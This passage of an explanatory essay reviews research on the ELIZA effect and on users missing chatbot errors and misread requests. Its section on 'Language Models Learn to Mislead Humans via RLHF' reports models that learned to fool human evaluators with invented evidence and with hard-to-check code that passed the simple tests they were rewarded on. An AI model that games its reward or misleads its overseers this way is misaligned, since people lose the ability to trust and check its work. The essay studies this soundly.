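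GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, was the most accurate judge, with 89% accuracy overall but only 59% on ELIZA. Hager and colleagues suggest that it detects the statistical patterns of language models rather than machines in general. Some of the human judges seem to have made the same mistake by looking for ChatGPT, which ELIZA doesn't sound like.

### Longer answers and hesitant ones

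Testing whether fluency hides mistakes requires a different experiment. Participants see right and wrong answers, each in several wordings, and the experimenter counts how often they accept the wrong answers in each wording.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge whether a language model's answers are right. Its 301 participants each saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, along with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers chose questions on which the models ranged from very sure to very unsure, and the models were right only about half to two-thirds of the time.

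Steyvers and colleagues first measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones when the model explained itself in its usual way. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants were more confident in the right one 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which ordinary users don't see, scored between 75% and 78% on the same measure. So the internal probabilities contained information about the models' likely mistakes that was missing from the explanations.

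A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the wording. The model opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the statements with no explanation had a median of 9.

Longer explanations made people more confident. The data were 25 times likelier if long explanations raised confidence more than short ones than if length made no difference (a Bayes factor of 25). Going from no explanation to a short one had an even clearer effect. But longer explanations didn't help people spot mistakes. On the same scale, where guessing gives 50%, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data favoured no real difference.

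The long explanations raised people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike. They did not make people worse at telling the two apart, since people could barely do that anyway. The added confidence still matters in practice, because someone who looks things up only when in doubt will look up fewer wrong answers. But this effect is different from a smooth sentence hiding a flaw that a rough one would have shown.

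Making an explanation longer can also change its content, because a 100-word explanation contains reasons, whether or not they're good ones. Hedging can change content too. One question asked what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it gave as a reason for doubt that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible when they're stuck together.

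Hedges had the strongest effect in the experiment. "I am not sure" greatly lowered people's confidence for every model and both kinds of question. Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed only the cases in which the tone happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were much closer to the truth, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

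Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, however. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to make use of a warning. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an imaginary AI search engine. When its replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a review of this literature, adds that the people with access to the AI did less fact-checking and performed worse.

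Both experiments suggest that people take notice when a chatbot expresses doubt in plain words. But such wording would probably do little about misreadings, because a model that hedges honestly is expressing doubt about its answer to the question as it understood it. The chatbot that misread the question about frozen stock could have been entirely sure of "three to four days". It should have doubted its reading of the question, and neither experiment included that kind of doubt.

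### Explanations, citations and clear prose

Several newer studies find the same problem with explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers drawn from documents. Some had only the document, some also had an explanation written by a language model, and others had top-ranked passages. The explanation made people accept more answers and trust the AI more, and it was associated with poorer detection of the AI's errors. The passages made people accept fewer answers.

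Explanations and passages both give the reader more text, so if the amount of readable text were responsible, the passages should have raised acceptance too. More likely, explanations raised acceptance because they argue for the answer, while passages leave readers to work it out themselves. The result is only weak evidence against processing fluency as the main cause, since explanations and passages differ in many ways.

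*Trust Me on This* (2026) is closer to ordinary use. Participants compared responses and chose the one they found more trustworthy. Many chose the objectively worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Presentation can therefore outweigh quality, though how easy a response is to act on is hardly a matter of style. Clarity and detail also occur together in such responses, so their effects are hard to separate.

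*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment with roughly 400 people in which researchers made a chatbot's answers warmer, tailored them to the user's situation, or did both. Both changes made the answers easier to read, but neither readability nor length predicted how far people were persuaded. The researchers caution that they can't fully separate readability from the warmth and tailoring that produced it. Still, if readability had a large effect of its own, it ought to have shown up here. Its absence fits the small effect Reber and Schwarz found with coloured type.

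Citations are a better-tested cue, and they have nothing to do with the quality of the prose. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people type ten questions of their own and rate how far they trusted each answer. The answers came from ChatGPT, were cut to three sentences, and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw real search results about the answer as citations, while others saw citations taken at random from other participants' questions.

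Participants gave higher ratings to answers with citations, but five citations did no better than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. Participants checked the links on fewer than one in ten of the 1,976 answers with citations, and those who did check gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people check when they are already suspicious, though finding an irrelevant link could also make someone suspicious.

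A bracketed citation number matters for the theories because it doesn't make an answer more fluent, or more accurate when it points to the wrong page. It is a sign that the answer can be checked, and people seem to treat the answer as if somebody had already checked it.

None of these experiments showed people the same answer in both clean and clumsy prose and compared how many mistakes they caught. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger is that good prose hides mistakes. Their evaluators scored answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and missed well-formed errors. This account is believable and based on direct observation, but the researchers never varied the form of the answers, so the evaluators might also have missed badly written errors because they were tired.

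There is also some evidence that readers will find a coherent story in machine text without any special polish. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether 80 readers could work out which steps in such texts had led to which others. They got 29% right, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody got more than half. Neither a scientific education nor frequent use of AI helped. This is close to what Garfinkel described, because the readers looked for a pattern and found one that wasn't the model's. However, the study tested how people misread a machine, so it isn't direct evidence of how they respond when a machine misunderstands them.

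### Same words, different label

Researchers can test whether people judge a text by its supposed author as well as its wording by showing them the same text and changing only the stated author.

Yin and colleagues (2024) found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans did, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. This is better evidence about feeling understood than anything from the 1960s, because the researchers varied whether people believed a reply came from an AI.

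With facts and judgments, an AI label can have the opposite effect. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* tested this with assessments connected with the 2024 Olympic Games. Participants were more confident in their own judgments after seeing information labelled as coming from an AI than after seeing information labelled as coming from an expert. The difference was reliable but small, about 0.1 on the researchers' scale, and extra information raised confidence whichever label it carried. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* cites an experiment by Colombatto and Fleming in which people attributed more confidence to an AI than to another human who had given the same response.

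These findings seem to conflict, probably because they concern different things. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes crediting a system with experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from crediting it with intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. People who feel heard have credited the other party with some experience, while accepting a forecast about a match requires crediting the forecaster only with intelligence. An "AI" label could easily lower the first kind of credit and raise the second. Describing the same technology as a companion also changes which mental capacities people credit it with, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025).

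It would be convenient to conclude that labelling a chatbot as AI makes people more alert to its misreadings. Nothing in these experiments supports that. If anything, a label that makes people feel less understood and more confident in the information might do harm, because people would then blame any coldness on the machine and still accept what it told them. (This is speculation. None of these studies planted a reply that answered the wrong question.)

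The label results do weaken any theory that explains the whole ELIZA effect by the words on the screen.

### What people infer from earlier answers

According to the earned-trust theory, people stop checking a system that has usually been right. Supporting this theory requires evidence of what people conclude from a system's record, and those conclusions turn out to be questionable even when the record is accurate.

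Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, studied how people generalize from one answer to the next. They showed people whether a system got a particular question right, then had them predict whether it would get a different question right. They collected about 19,000 predictions on 79 kinds of task.

We make predictions like this about each other all the time. If a colleague can do calculus, we assume they can add up a restaurant bill, so we don't check it. This works because human abilities tend to come in a familiar order. A language model's abilities don't have to follow that order, and it may do the hard task but get the easy one wrong. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had encouraged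 people to trust it where it wasn't reliable.

This danger is different from complacency. Complacent users may judge correctly how good the system is, but these users misjudge which tasks it is good at. People don't make that mistake with a calculator, because they don't expect it to translate French. Learned generalization contributes to both dangers, since it produces the system's successes and also makes them uneven across tasks.

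Users may also credit an AI with a good track record based on answers that nobody checked. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people who saw the AI's explanations trusted the AI more overall, but they didn't trust the explanations any more than the other supporting material. The researchers suggest that participants accepted more answers, inferred that the AI must be accurate, and so trusted it more.

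Practice and knowledge of language models don't reliably make people better at telling humans from machines. The more games Jones and Bergen's 2023 judges had played, the more often they were right about both humans and machines. In the three-party test, where judges got no feedback after each round, experience made a difference among the paid participants but not among the students. Knowing about language models was associated with better judgments in 2023 but not in 2024, and it had no consistent effect in 2026.

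People do seem to notice visible slips. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers first watched a small group use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants lost confidence when a link was broken, when a source looked disreputable, or when ChatGPT changed its answer. But they altered their own answers in only 3 of 47 cases. The researchers ran this part to find promising features to test, not to produce statistics, so the 3 in 47 suggests a problem but isn't a reliable rate.

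The most important test of the earned-trust theory would vary a system's record and count how often people then check its answers. None of these studies does this, though Vafa and colleagues come closest. They recorded people's predictions about a system, not how carefully people read its replies.

### Wrong facts and misread requests

Almost all the experiments on wording, citations and explanations concern wrong facts. Few experiments measure how many users notice when a machine has misread a request, and none of the studies described above does.

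Wrong facts and misreadings both leave the user with a bad answer, but people catch them in different ways. Catching a wrong fact requires knowing the fact or looking it up, while catching a misreading requires only remembering what you meant and comparing it with what the reply is about. The person with the frozen stock needn't know anything about food safety to notice that the reply didn't mention the freezer. So people might be much better at catching misreadings than Steyvers's participants were at catching wrong exam answers. They might also be worse, because somebody looking up a fact at least knows there is something to check.

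Neither Steyvers's participants nor Reber and Schwarz's students had asked the questions themselves, so they had no requests that could be misread. Oliveira and colleagues noticed a related problem among their evaluators, who often confused criteria such as correctness and relevance. An evaluator who confuses these two could well accept a true answer to the wrong question.

Ding and colleagues let people ask their own questions, so ChatGPT may have misread a few of them. But a participant who noticed a misreading could only give a lower trust rating, which looks the same as a lower rating for any other reason.

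The closest experiment is in *AInimation* (2026), which describes a way to animate how the parts of a prompt turn into the parts of the response. The researchers highlighted an instruction in a prompt and asked people how confident they were that the AI had interpreted and followed it correctly. With the animation, people were 0.62 points more confident on a five-point scale, an increase of about 20%.

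The researchers told participants that the AI was imperfect and might not follow instructions, but every response in the experiment followed its instruction. The added confidence was therefore justified each time, and the experiment did not test whether participants would miss a misreading.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they recorded | Kind of mistake involved |
|---|---|---|---|
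| Jones and Bergen, three-party test | The program and its persona | Which partner the judge thought was human | None planted |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and hedging | Confidence that an answer was right | Wrong facts |
| *To Believe or Not To Believe* | Supporting material | Acceptance, trust and errors caught | Wrong answers about documents |
| Ding and colleagues | Citations | Trust ratings and link checks | None planted, but users asked their own questions |
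| *AInimation* | Animation | Confidence that the AI followed an instruction | Misread requests, with none present |

A small change to the animation experiment would provide the missing test. If a quarter of the responses followed a different instruction without participants being told, the researchers could see whether the animation helped people spot those responses or just raised their trust in all of them. The second outcome is a real possibility, since random citations also raised trust. The researchers could then present the responses that misread the instruction in polished and clumsy versions, to measure how much polished prose hides the misunderstanding.

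## Tests of language models: what they understand and when they ask

ELIZA's users credited it with understanding it didn't have, as anyone can confirm by reading the DOCTOR script. Bonard points out that reading a language model's code doesn't settle whether the model understands. Engineers can print every number inside the network and still be unable to follow how those numbers turn a question into a reply. To find out, people have to argue from how the model learns or test what it does.

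How widespread the ELIZA effect is today depends on whether language models understand what people tell them. If they understand nothing, everyone who feels understood by one is mistaken. If they usually understand, most of those people are right, and the effect is limited to cases where a model misunderstands someone who had good reason to expect it to understand.

### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

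The best-known argument that it can't comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. (NLU is natural language understanding.) They call anything observable about language its form: marks on a page, pixels, movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, namely what a speaker wants to get across. They write it as

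M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. Each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression with an intent that it can convey, and to understand is to work back from e to i. A program that learns only by predicting text gets an enormous number of examples of e and never sees an i. Bender and Koller conclude that it has nothing to learn the pairing from. More text wouldn't help, because it would only supply more of e.

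They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph. The octopus taps the cable and, without ever seeing the islands, becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often sent that after messages with similar words, and A may well accept it. But when a bear attacks and A, who has only some sticks, begs for help, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

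The catapult exchange resembles ELIZA. Bender and Koller argue that A accepts the octopus's reply only because A supplies all of its meaning, which is close to what Garfinkel concluded about his students. The compliment also hides the fact that the octopus could not follow the instructions at all.

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems that learn from form alone. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from pictures paired with text, or from reading exercises that mark which statement follows from which. They also accept that a learner might work out what the programming language Java means from enough Java programs. The programs would have to include unit tests, which pair an input with the output a program should give, and the learner would have to recognize the tests. Developers now train chatbots on pictures, the results of running code and people's ratings of their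 replies. The argument therefore doesn't show that these chatbots lack understanding, but it is still a good reason not to infer understanding from fluent text.

Bonard has a more general objection to arguments from training. Even if children need some knowledge of objects and events before they can learn a language, a network that starts with none may still acquire some. Working out what a writer is trying to get across might be the easiest way to predict the writer's next word, in which case training for prediction would produce something like the ability that Bender and Koller thought it couldn't. Bonard claims only that nobody can rule this out by looking at the training method.

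The models have also improved. In 2019 Bender and Koller typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice. This doesn't quite refute Bender and Koller, who wrote that if programs that had never seen a translation learned to translate as well as programs that had, this would suggest that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender of their view can say the same about any task, but each time, "understanding" has less to do with whether a user gets a good answer.

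Stone and Stojnić start instead with what the chatbot produces, and argue that its sentences have their ordinary meaning. If someone asks Claude for the capital of Spain and it replies "Madrid is the capital of Spain", they hold that the sentence means what it always means in English, and is true. This contradicts an influential view, going back to Grice, that a sentence means something only if whoever produced it intended to communicate, since a chatbot probably intends nothing. Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar", which a sentence can clear without a mind behind it. They need this conclusion to criticize chatbots, because a reply can't be false unless it means something.

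Their main example is the conversation in which ChatGPT praised essays it had never opened. When Amanda Guinzburg asked how it would know which essays were strongest, ChatGPT replied that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". They argue that this was an ordinary false statement whose plain meaning encouraged Guinzburg to overrate the program. DOCTOR's users mostly came to overrate it on their own.

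The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they address different parts of a conversation. Stone and Stojnić ask whether a system's output has meaning. Bender and Koller define understanding as getting from the user's words to what the user intended, so misinterpreting a request is a failure of understanding in their sense. Researchers can test for such failures without first settling whether a model has a mind, by giving it a request whose intent they know and seeing what it does.

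### Explaining a concept and misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that can explain a concept can also use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then fails to write lines that rhyme this way. When the researchers ask whether its lines rhyme, it correctly answers that they don't. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, façades that imitate real settlements.

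The argument starts with why exams work on people. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get haikus wrong consistently, so a few questions reveal the mistake. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. A set of questions is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. Good exam questions work as keystones, but only for human misunderstandings. A model that can misunderstand in ways no human does could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong *f*.

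The main experiment used the definition of each concept as its keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. When they then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met given requirements and 40% of the time at editing one. The paper gives a failure rate of 0.55 for judging whether an example was genuine. On its scale 1 means guessing, so the models were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases.

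The experiment had no human comparison group. The researchers assume that a person who can define a concept can use it, and they support this with examples of mistakes that such a person wouldn't make. The assumption is reasonable for haikus but less so for literary techniques in general, because some students can recite the definition of irony but can't find examples of it in a novel.

The models were also GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of that period, which are now several generations old. A further test suggests that part of the problem depended on the kind of model. The researchers had models produce examples and later judge the same examples, scoring them from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, scored 0.03. (But o3-mini did badly, at 0.66, when it had to mark its own answers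 to questions it had written itself.)

Newer evidence on plain comprehension is more favorable to models. An earlier study reported that people beat them on short puzzle statements designed to mislead readers. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, published in March 2026, repeated the comparison. People did reasonably well when they could look back and forth between the statements and the question. When the researchers made rereading harder, people did worse than a range of models, and o1-mini and GPT-5 made no mistakes.

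In 2026, AI models settled several long-open mathematical problems, and computer proof checkers accepted some of the proofs. A proof passes such a check only if it applies every definition correctly at every step, so a model can do much more with a concept than recite its definition.

This doesn't invalidate the potemkin results, because mathematicians' problems have two advantages that most requests lack. A proof checker rejects any misapplied definition, so the system can catch its mistakes and try again. Mathematicians had also fixed the wording of the question long before, so nobody had to guess what it meant. The person with the frozen chicken stock had neither a checker nor an agreed wording.

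DOCTOR understood nothing, in the sense that it never worked out a user's intent from their words. A current model usually does, so people have good reasons to trust it that ELIZA's users lacked. They also have less reason to suspect any particular reply, so the model's occasional misreadings are probably harder to spot, as the earned-trust theory predicts.

### How training changed the failures

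How easily people notice a model's mistakes also depends on what its developers reward. Two studies from 2024 showed this with models that are now mainly of historical interest.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. Others had further training to follow instructions, often with human feedback. The tasks were sums, anagrams, questions about cities and science, and practical jobs such as rearranging an agenda. The researchers classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, excuses and output that wasn't an answer.

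The larger, instruction-trained models got more questions right but also more wrong, because they avoided far fewer questions (GPT-4 avoided almost none) and often gave plausible wrong answers instead. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers wanted models that looked diligent, and that training usually penalized hedged answers.

Raw models avoided answering more often than instruction-trained models, but some of that avoidance was failed output rather than proper refusal. Raw models often produced text that nobody could interpret as an answer, much as ELIZA sometimes printed ungrammatical lines. These failures happened to be easy to notice, and instruction training largely removed them. Their removal does not mean that raw models had been better at recognizing their limits.

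The researchers also had people mark the models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or say they were unsure. Easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check, were the only questions on which people seldom accepted a wrong answer. People could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to those questions.

Most of the participants weren't experts, and the comparison left out models that use outside tools or elaborate reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples in which models too new for the paper, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempted tasks they couldn't do instead of declining. These examples are anecdotes and can't be used to estimate how often this happened.

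The other 2024 study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues), isolated one common kind of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's replies, train a scoring program to imitate those judgments, and then adjust the model so that its replies score well. This method rewards whatever people approve of, including mistakes they don't catch, and the study measured how much that matters.

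"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" tested small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Paid readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model wrote programs, which experienced student programmers had ten minutes to test. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted many more of the wrong answers after it.

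| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Predicted approval from readers doing this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users in general | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Most of the details suggest that this came from changes in content rather than smoother prose. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One reader, shown made-up figures about academic publishing, commented that "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The same argument might have persuaded that reader even if it had been badly spelled.

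The programming results go further against the fluency explanation. After RLHF, the wrong programs were *harder* to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic. The student programmers couldn't follow them, so they relied on running a few tests of their own, which the programs tended to pass. They even spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones. Processing fluency predicts that mistakes in less readable output should be easier to catch, and here they were harder. (Code is a special case, since a reader who gives up on an essay can't run it instead.)

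Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, and these misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the imperfect reward is the most likely cause. The models' mistakes in the study were wrong answers to clear questions, so it doesn't show that RLHF also hides misreadings, though it could. A rater who skims a tidy reply about refrigerated stock may forget that the question was about the freezer and approve it, and the training would then reward the misreading.

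### Declining and guessing

Models released since then differ enormously in how they handle questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares AI models, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Wrong answers lose points, and declining to answer costs nothing. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

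wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, and shows how often it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. The questions all have answers, so a high rate means that the model often guesses when it doesn't know, not that it is fooled by unanswerable ones.

In fall 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, and had an overall score of 46. That score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 32% it didn't get right gives a rate of roughly 69%.

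Suppose two models each answer 68 out of 100 questions correctly and never give partial answers. The first gives wrong answers to 69% of the remaining questions, or about 22, and declines the other 10. The second gives wrong answers to 4% of them, or about 1, and declines the other 31. When the first model gives an answer, it is right about 76% of the time, compared with about 98% for the second. A user can't tell from a single answer which kind of model wrote it.

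A low rate doesn't mean a model knows much. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that declined to answer every question would score 0% and be useless. But a model can combine knowledge with restraint, since Gemini 4 Carbon also had the best overall score on the newer version.

The leading models all write fluent English and rely on learned generalization, so neither property can explain why one guesses on 4% of the questions it fails and another on roughly 69%. The tendency to answer every question is a separate property, as it was for Weizenbaum's two scripts, but it now varies by degree. Developers can presumably change it by changing what they reward.

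However, a model that declines to answer when it lacks a fact may still misread a request without any sign of doubt, as in the chicken stock example.

### Asking what the user meant

*MIST* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. In its simulated smart homes, a model receives a written description of the house and its devices, then a spoken request. Some requests could apply to more than one thing, such as a bedroom light in a house with two bedrooms. Others leave out necessary information, such as the temperature for a thermostat. The model is instructed that in such cases it "MUST ask for clarification" and never guess.

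Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, missed 93.3% of the ambiguous requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model in the same family, missed 10.6% of the cases where it should have asked a clarifying question. Despite the different wording, the two figures are almost certainly comparable, because both come from the same error analysis, which treats asking for clarification as a single category.

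Pro's figure should still be treated with some caution. A model that answered every request with a question would miss no ambiguous ones, and Pro mishandled 73.0% of the valid requests, which it should have carried out and confirmed. Some of those errors may have been needless questions. The requests were also synthetic, and Flash-Lite itself classified the models' replies. All three Gemini models in the test did badly when a user named something that didn't exist in the home, and often tried to carry out the command anyway.

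Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap between the models may exist because the larger ones are better at recognizing ambiguity or at obeying the instruction to ask. Either would be an advance on the 1960s, when a script writer who followed Weizenbaum's advice to reveal misunderstandings had to foresee each ambiguity. The prompt for the smart-home test gave a couple of sample questions, and Pro usually asked about combinations of rooms and devices that nobody had written a rule for.

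So learned generalization can also make misunderstandings easier to see, because it gives a system some ability to notice a second reading of a request. Whether the system then asks which reading is meant depends partly on whether the developer has told it to. The smart-home prompt explicitly told the model to ask, so a low miss rate there doesn't show how often models ask in ordinary use. Too many questions would also be tiresome. People may be glad of a question before they unlock a door, but they don't want a series of them just to turn on a light.

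People also leave much unsaid because their surroundings make it clear. *Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models fill such gaps, using 2,078 audio and video scenes, most of them synthetic and 277 recorded by actors. In most scenes a user wants something, and the model has to describe what. The best of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovered 82.9% of the key points contained in the spoken request but only 44.7% of those that depended on the picture, the background sound or the earlier conversation. The researchers designed the scenes to be difficult, so models probably do better in everyday use.

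The chicken stock question has the same kind of gap, because it didn't mention that the tub was in the freezer. A model could read every word correctly and still give the wrong answer. Asking "Is it in the fridge or the freezer?" would have solved the problem, and so would a reply that covered both. This test doesn't show which models would have asked, because the models only had to describe what the user wanted.

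The test also includes scenes in which someone says something that sounds like a request but isn't meant for the assistant. Eleven of the 14 models treated the remark as a request in more than half of these scenes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 40.6% of them. A user would notice if the assistant interrupted a conversation, but could more easily miss it turning off a light in another room.

A system can also misstate what a user wants without writing conversational prose. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on turning business questions into interactive charts with controls such as sliders. Even among the charts that worked and looked plausible, up to 77.5% left out or misrepresented the question's objective.

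## Conversation logs and surveys of users

Unlike most experiments and model tests, logs of real conversations involve a person who wanted something from the reply. Researchers have to work out from the text whether the reply failed and whether the person noticed.

### Failures in 100,000 conversations

For the invisible-failures study, Potts and Sudhof sampled 100,000 English conversations, dated 2023 and 2024, from a public collection called WildChat. People got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they typed, without identifying details. Three language models separately tagged each conversation for signals, such as whether the user corrected the chatbot or the reply missed what the user wanted. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, then used the tags to decide whether anything had failed and whether the user had reacted.

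The models found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those conversations the failure was invisible, and in 12% the user visibly reacted, for example by complaining, correcting the chatbot or asking again. In the rest, the user reacted to one problem but not to another.

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight patterns, which can overlap. One is the *silent mismatch*, a plausible answer to the wrong question, as in the chicken stock example. In another, the *confidence trap*, the chatbot gives wrong information without any sign of doubt, and the user accepts it. For example, someone might ask when a bridge opened, get the wrong year, and then ask for a speech to mark the anniversary. Each of these two patterns was more common than visible failures, so each accounted for more than 12% of all failures.

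The silent mismatch is a misinterpretation, while the confidence trap usually involves a wrong fact. Logs also provide better evidence that users were deceived in the confidence trap. A user who asks for an anniversary speech has shown that they believed the wrong date. After a silent mismatch, the only evidence may be that the user didn't complain.

### What a user's silence means

The 79% includes users who noticed the mistake and simply left. Potts and Sudhof's instructions to the annotating models describe the user in an invisible failure as someone who "walks away with a false sense of success", but a log can't show whether a user left with that impression.

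In the WildChat sample for an earlier version of the paper, 63.5% of conversations contained only one user message. A user who leaves after one message has no chance to react to the reply, so nearly every failure in these conversations counts as invisible. In conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures that were invisible dropped to 50%.

If every failure in a one-message conversation was invisible, those two percentages imply that about 58 of every 100 failures happened in such conversations. Of the 79 invisible failures in every 100, that leaves only about 21 in which the user kept typing and still gave no sign of a problem. Those 21 are much better evidence that people miss mistakes, though some of these users may have noticed and not bothered to object.

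Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked at what WildChat users did after a conversation ended. Among people who came back, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. These users had noticed that something was wrong but started again in a new conversation, so an annotator who read only the first one would have seen them stop replying.

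According to *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), real users often leave a task partway through because they are confused or no longer trust the system, whereas language models that simulate users in tests tend to carry on until they reach the goal. Using 735 WildChat conversations of eight turns each, Jeong and colleagues also had models predict, turn by turn, when the user would leave. GPT-5.4 picked the right turn in 3.9% of the conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. Predicting a departure is harder than judging a finished conversation, but these results are a reason to be careful about a language model's explanation of why a user left.

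The labels also have weaknesses. Potts and Sudhof report how well the annotators agreed with each other using kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For "invisible failure", kappa was 0.70 when the annotators had both the conversation and the tags, but 0.46 when they had the conversation alone, so a good part of the agreement came from the tags.

The 63% failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The earlier version of the paper counted only conversations tagged as missing the user's goal and put the rate at 18%, but its invisible share was almost the same, at 78%. This agreement is limited support for the figure, because both samples came from the same collection, where most people send one message and leave.

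### The same prompts on newer models

The conversations in WildChat used older models, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the prompts to newer ones and had the replies annotated. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most failures were still invisible.

They also tracked two habits that can lead to a misreading. One is answering when a clarifying question would have been appropriate. The other is making a silent assumption, which means settling an open point without telling the user.

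| What the annotators counted | Older models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering without clarifying | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| Silent assumptions | 15.8% | 10.0% |

Failures fell by more than three-quarters, but answering without clarifying fell by less than half and silent assumptions by a little over a third. Newer models still often guess what the user meant. They mostly guess well. Fewer than 10% of all replies failed, so more than half of the replies that skipped a clarifying question can't have been failures. This would be expected if learned generalization mainly makes a model better at working out what people mean and does less to make it reveal that it was guessing.

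I would not lean on the exact size of those changes.

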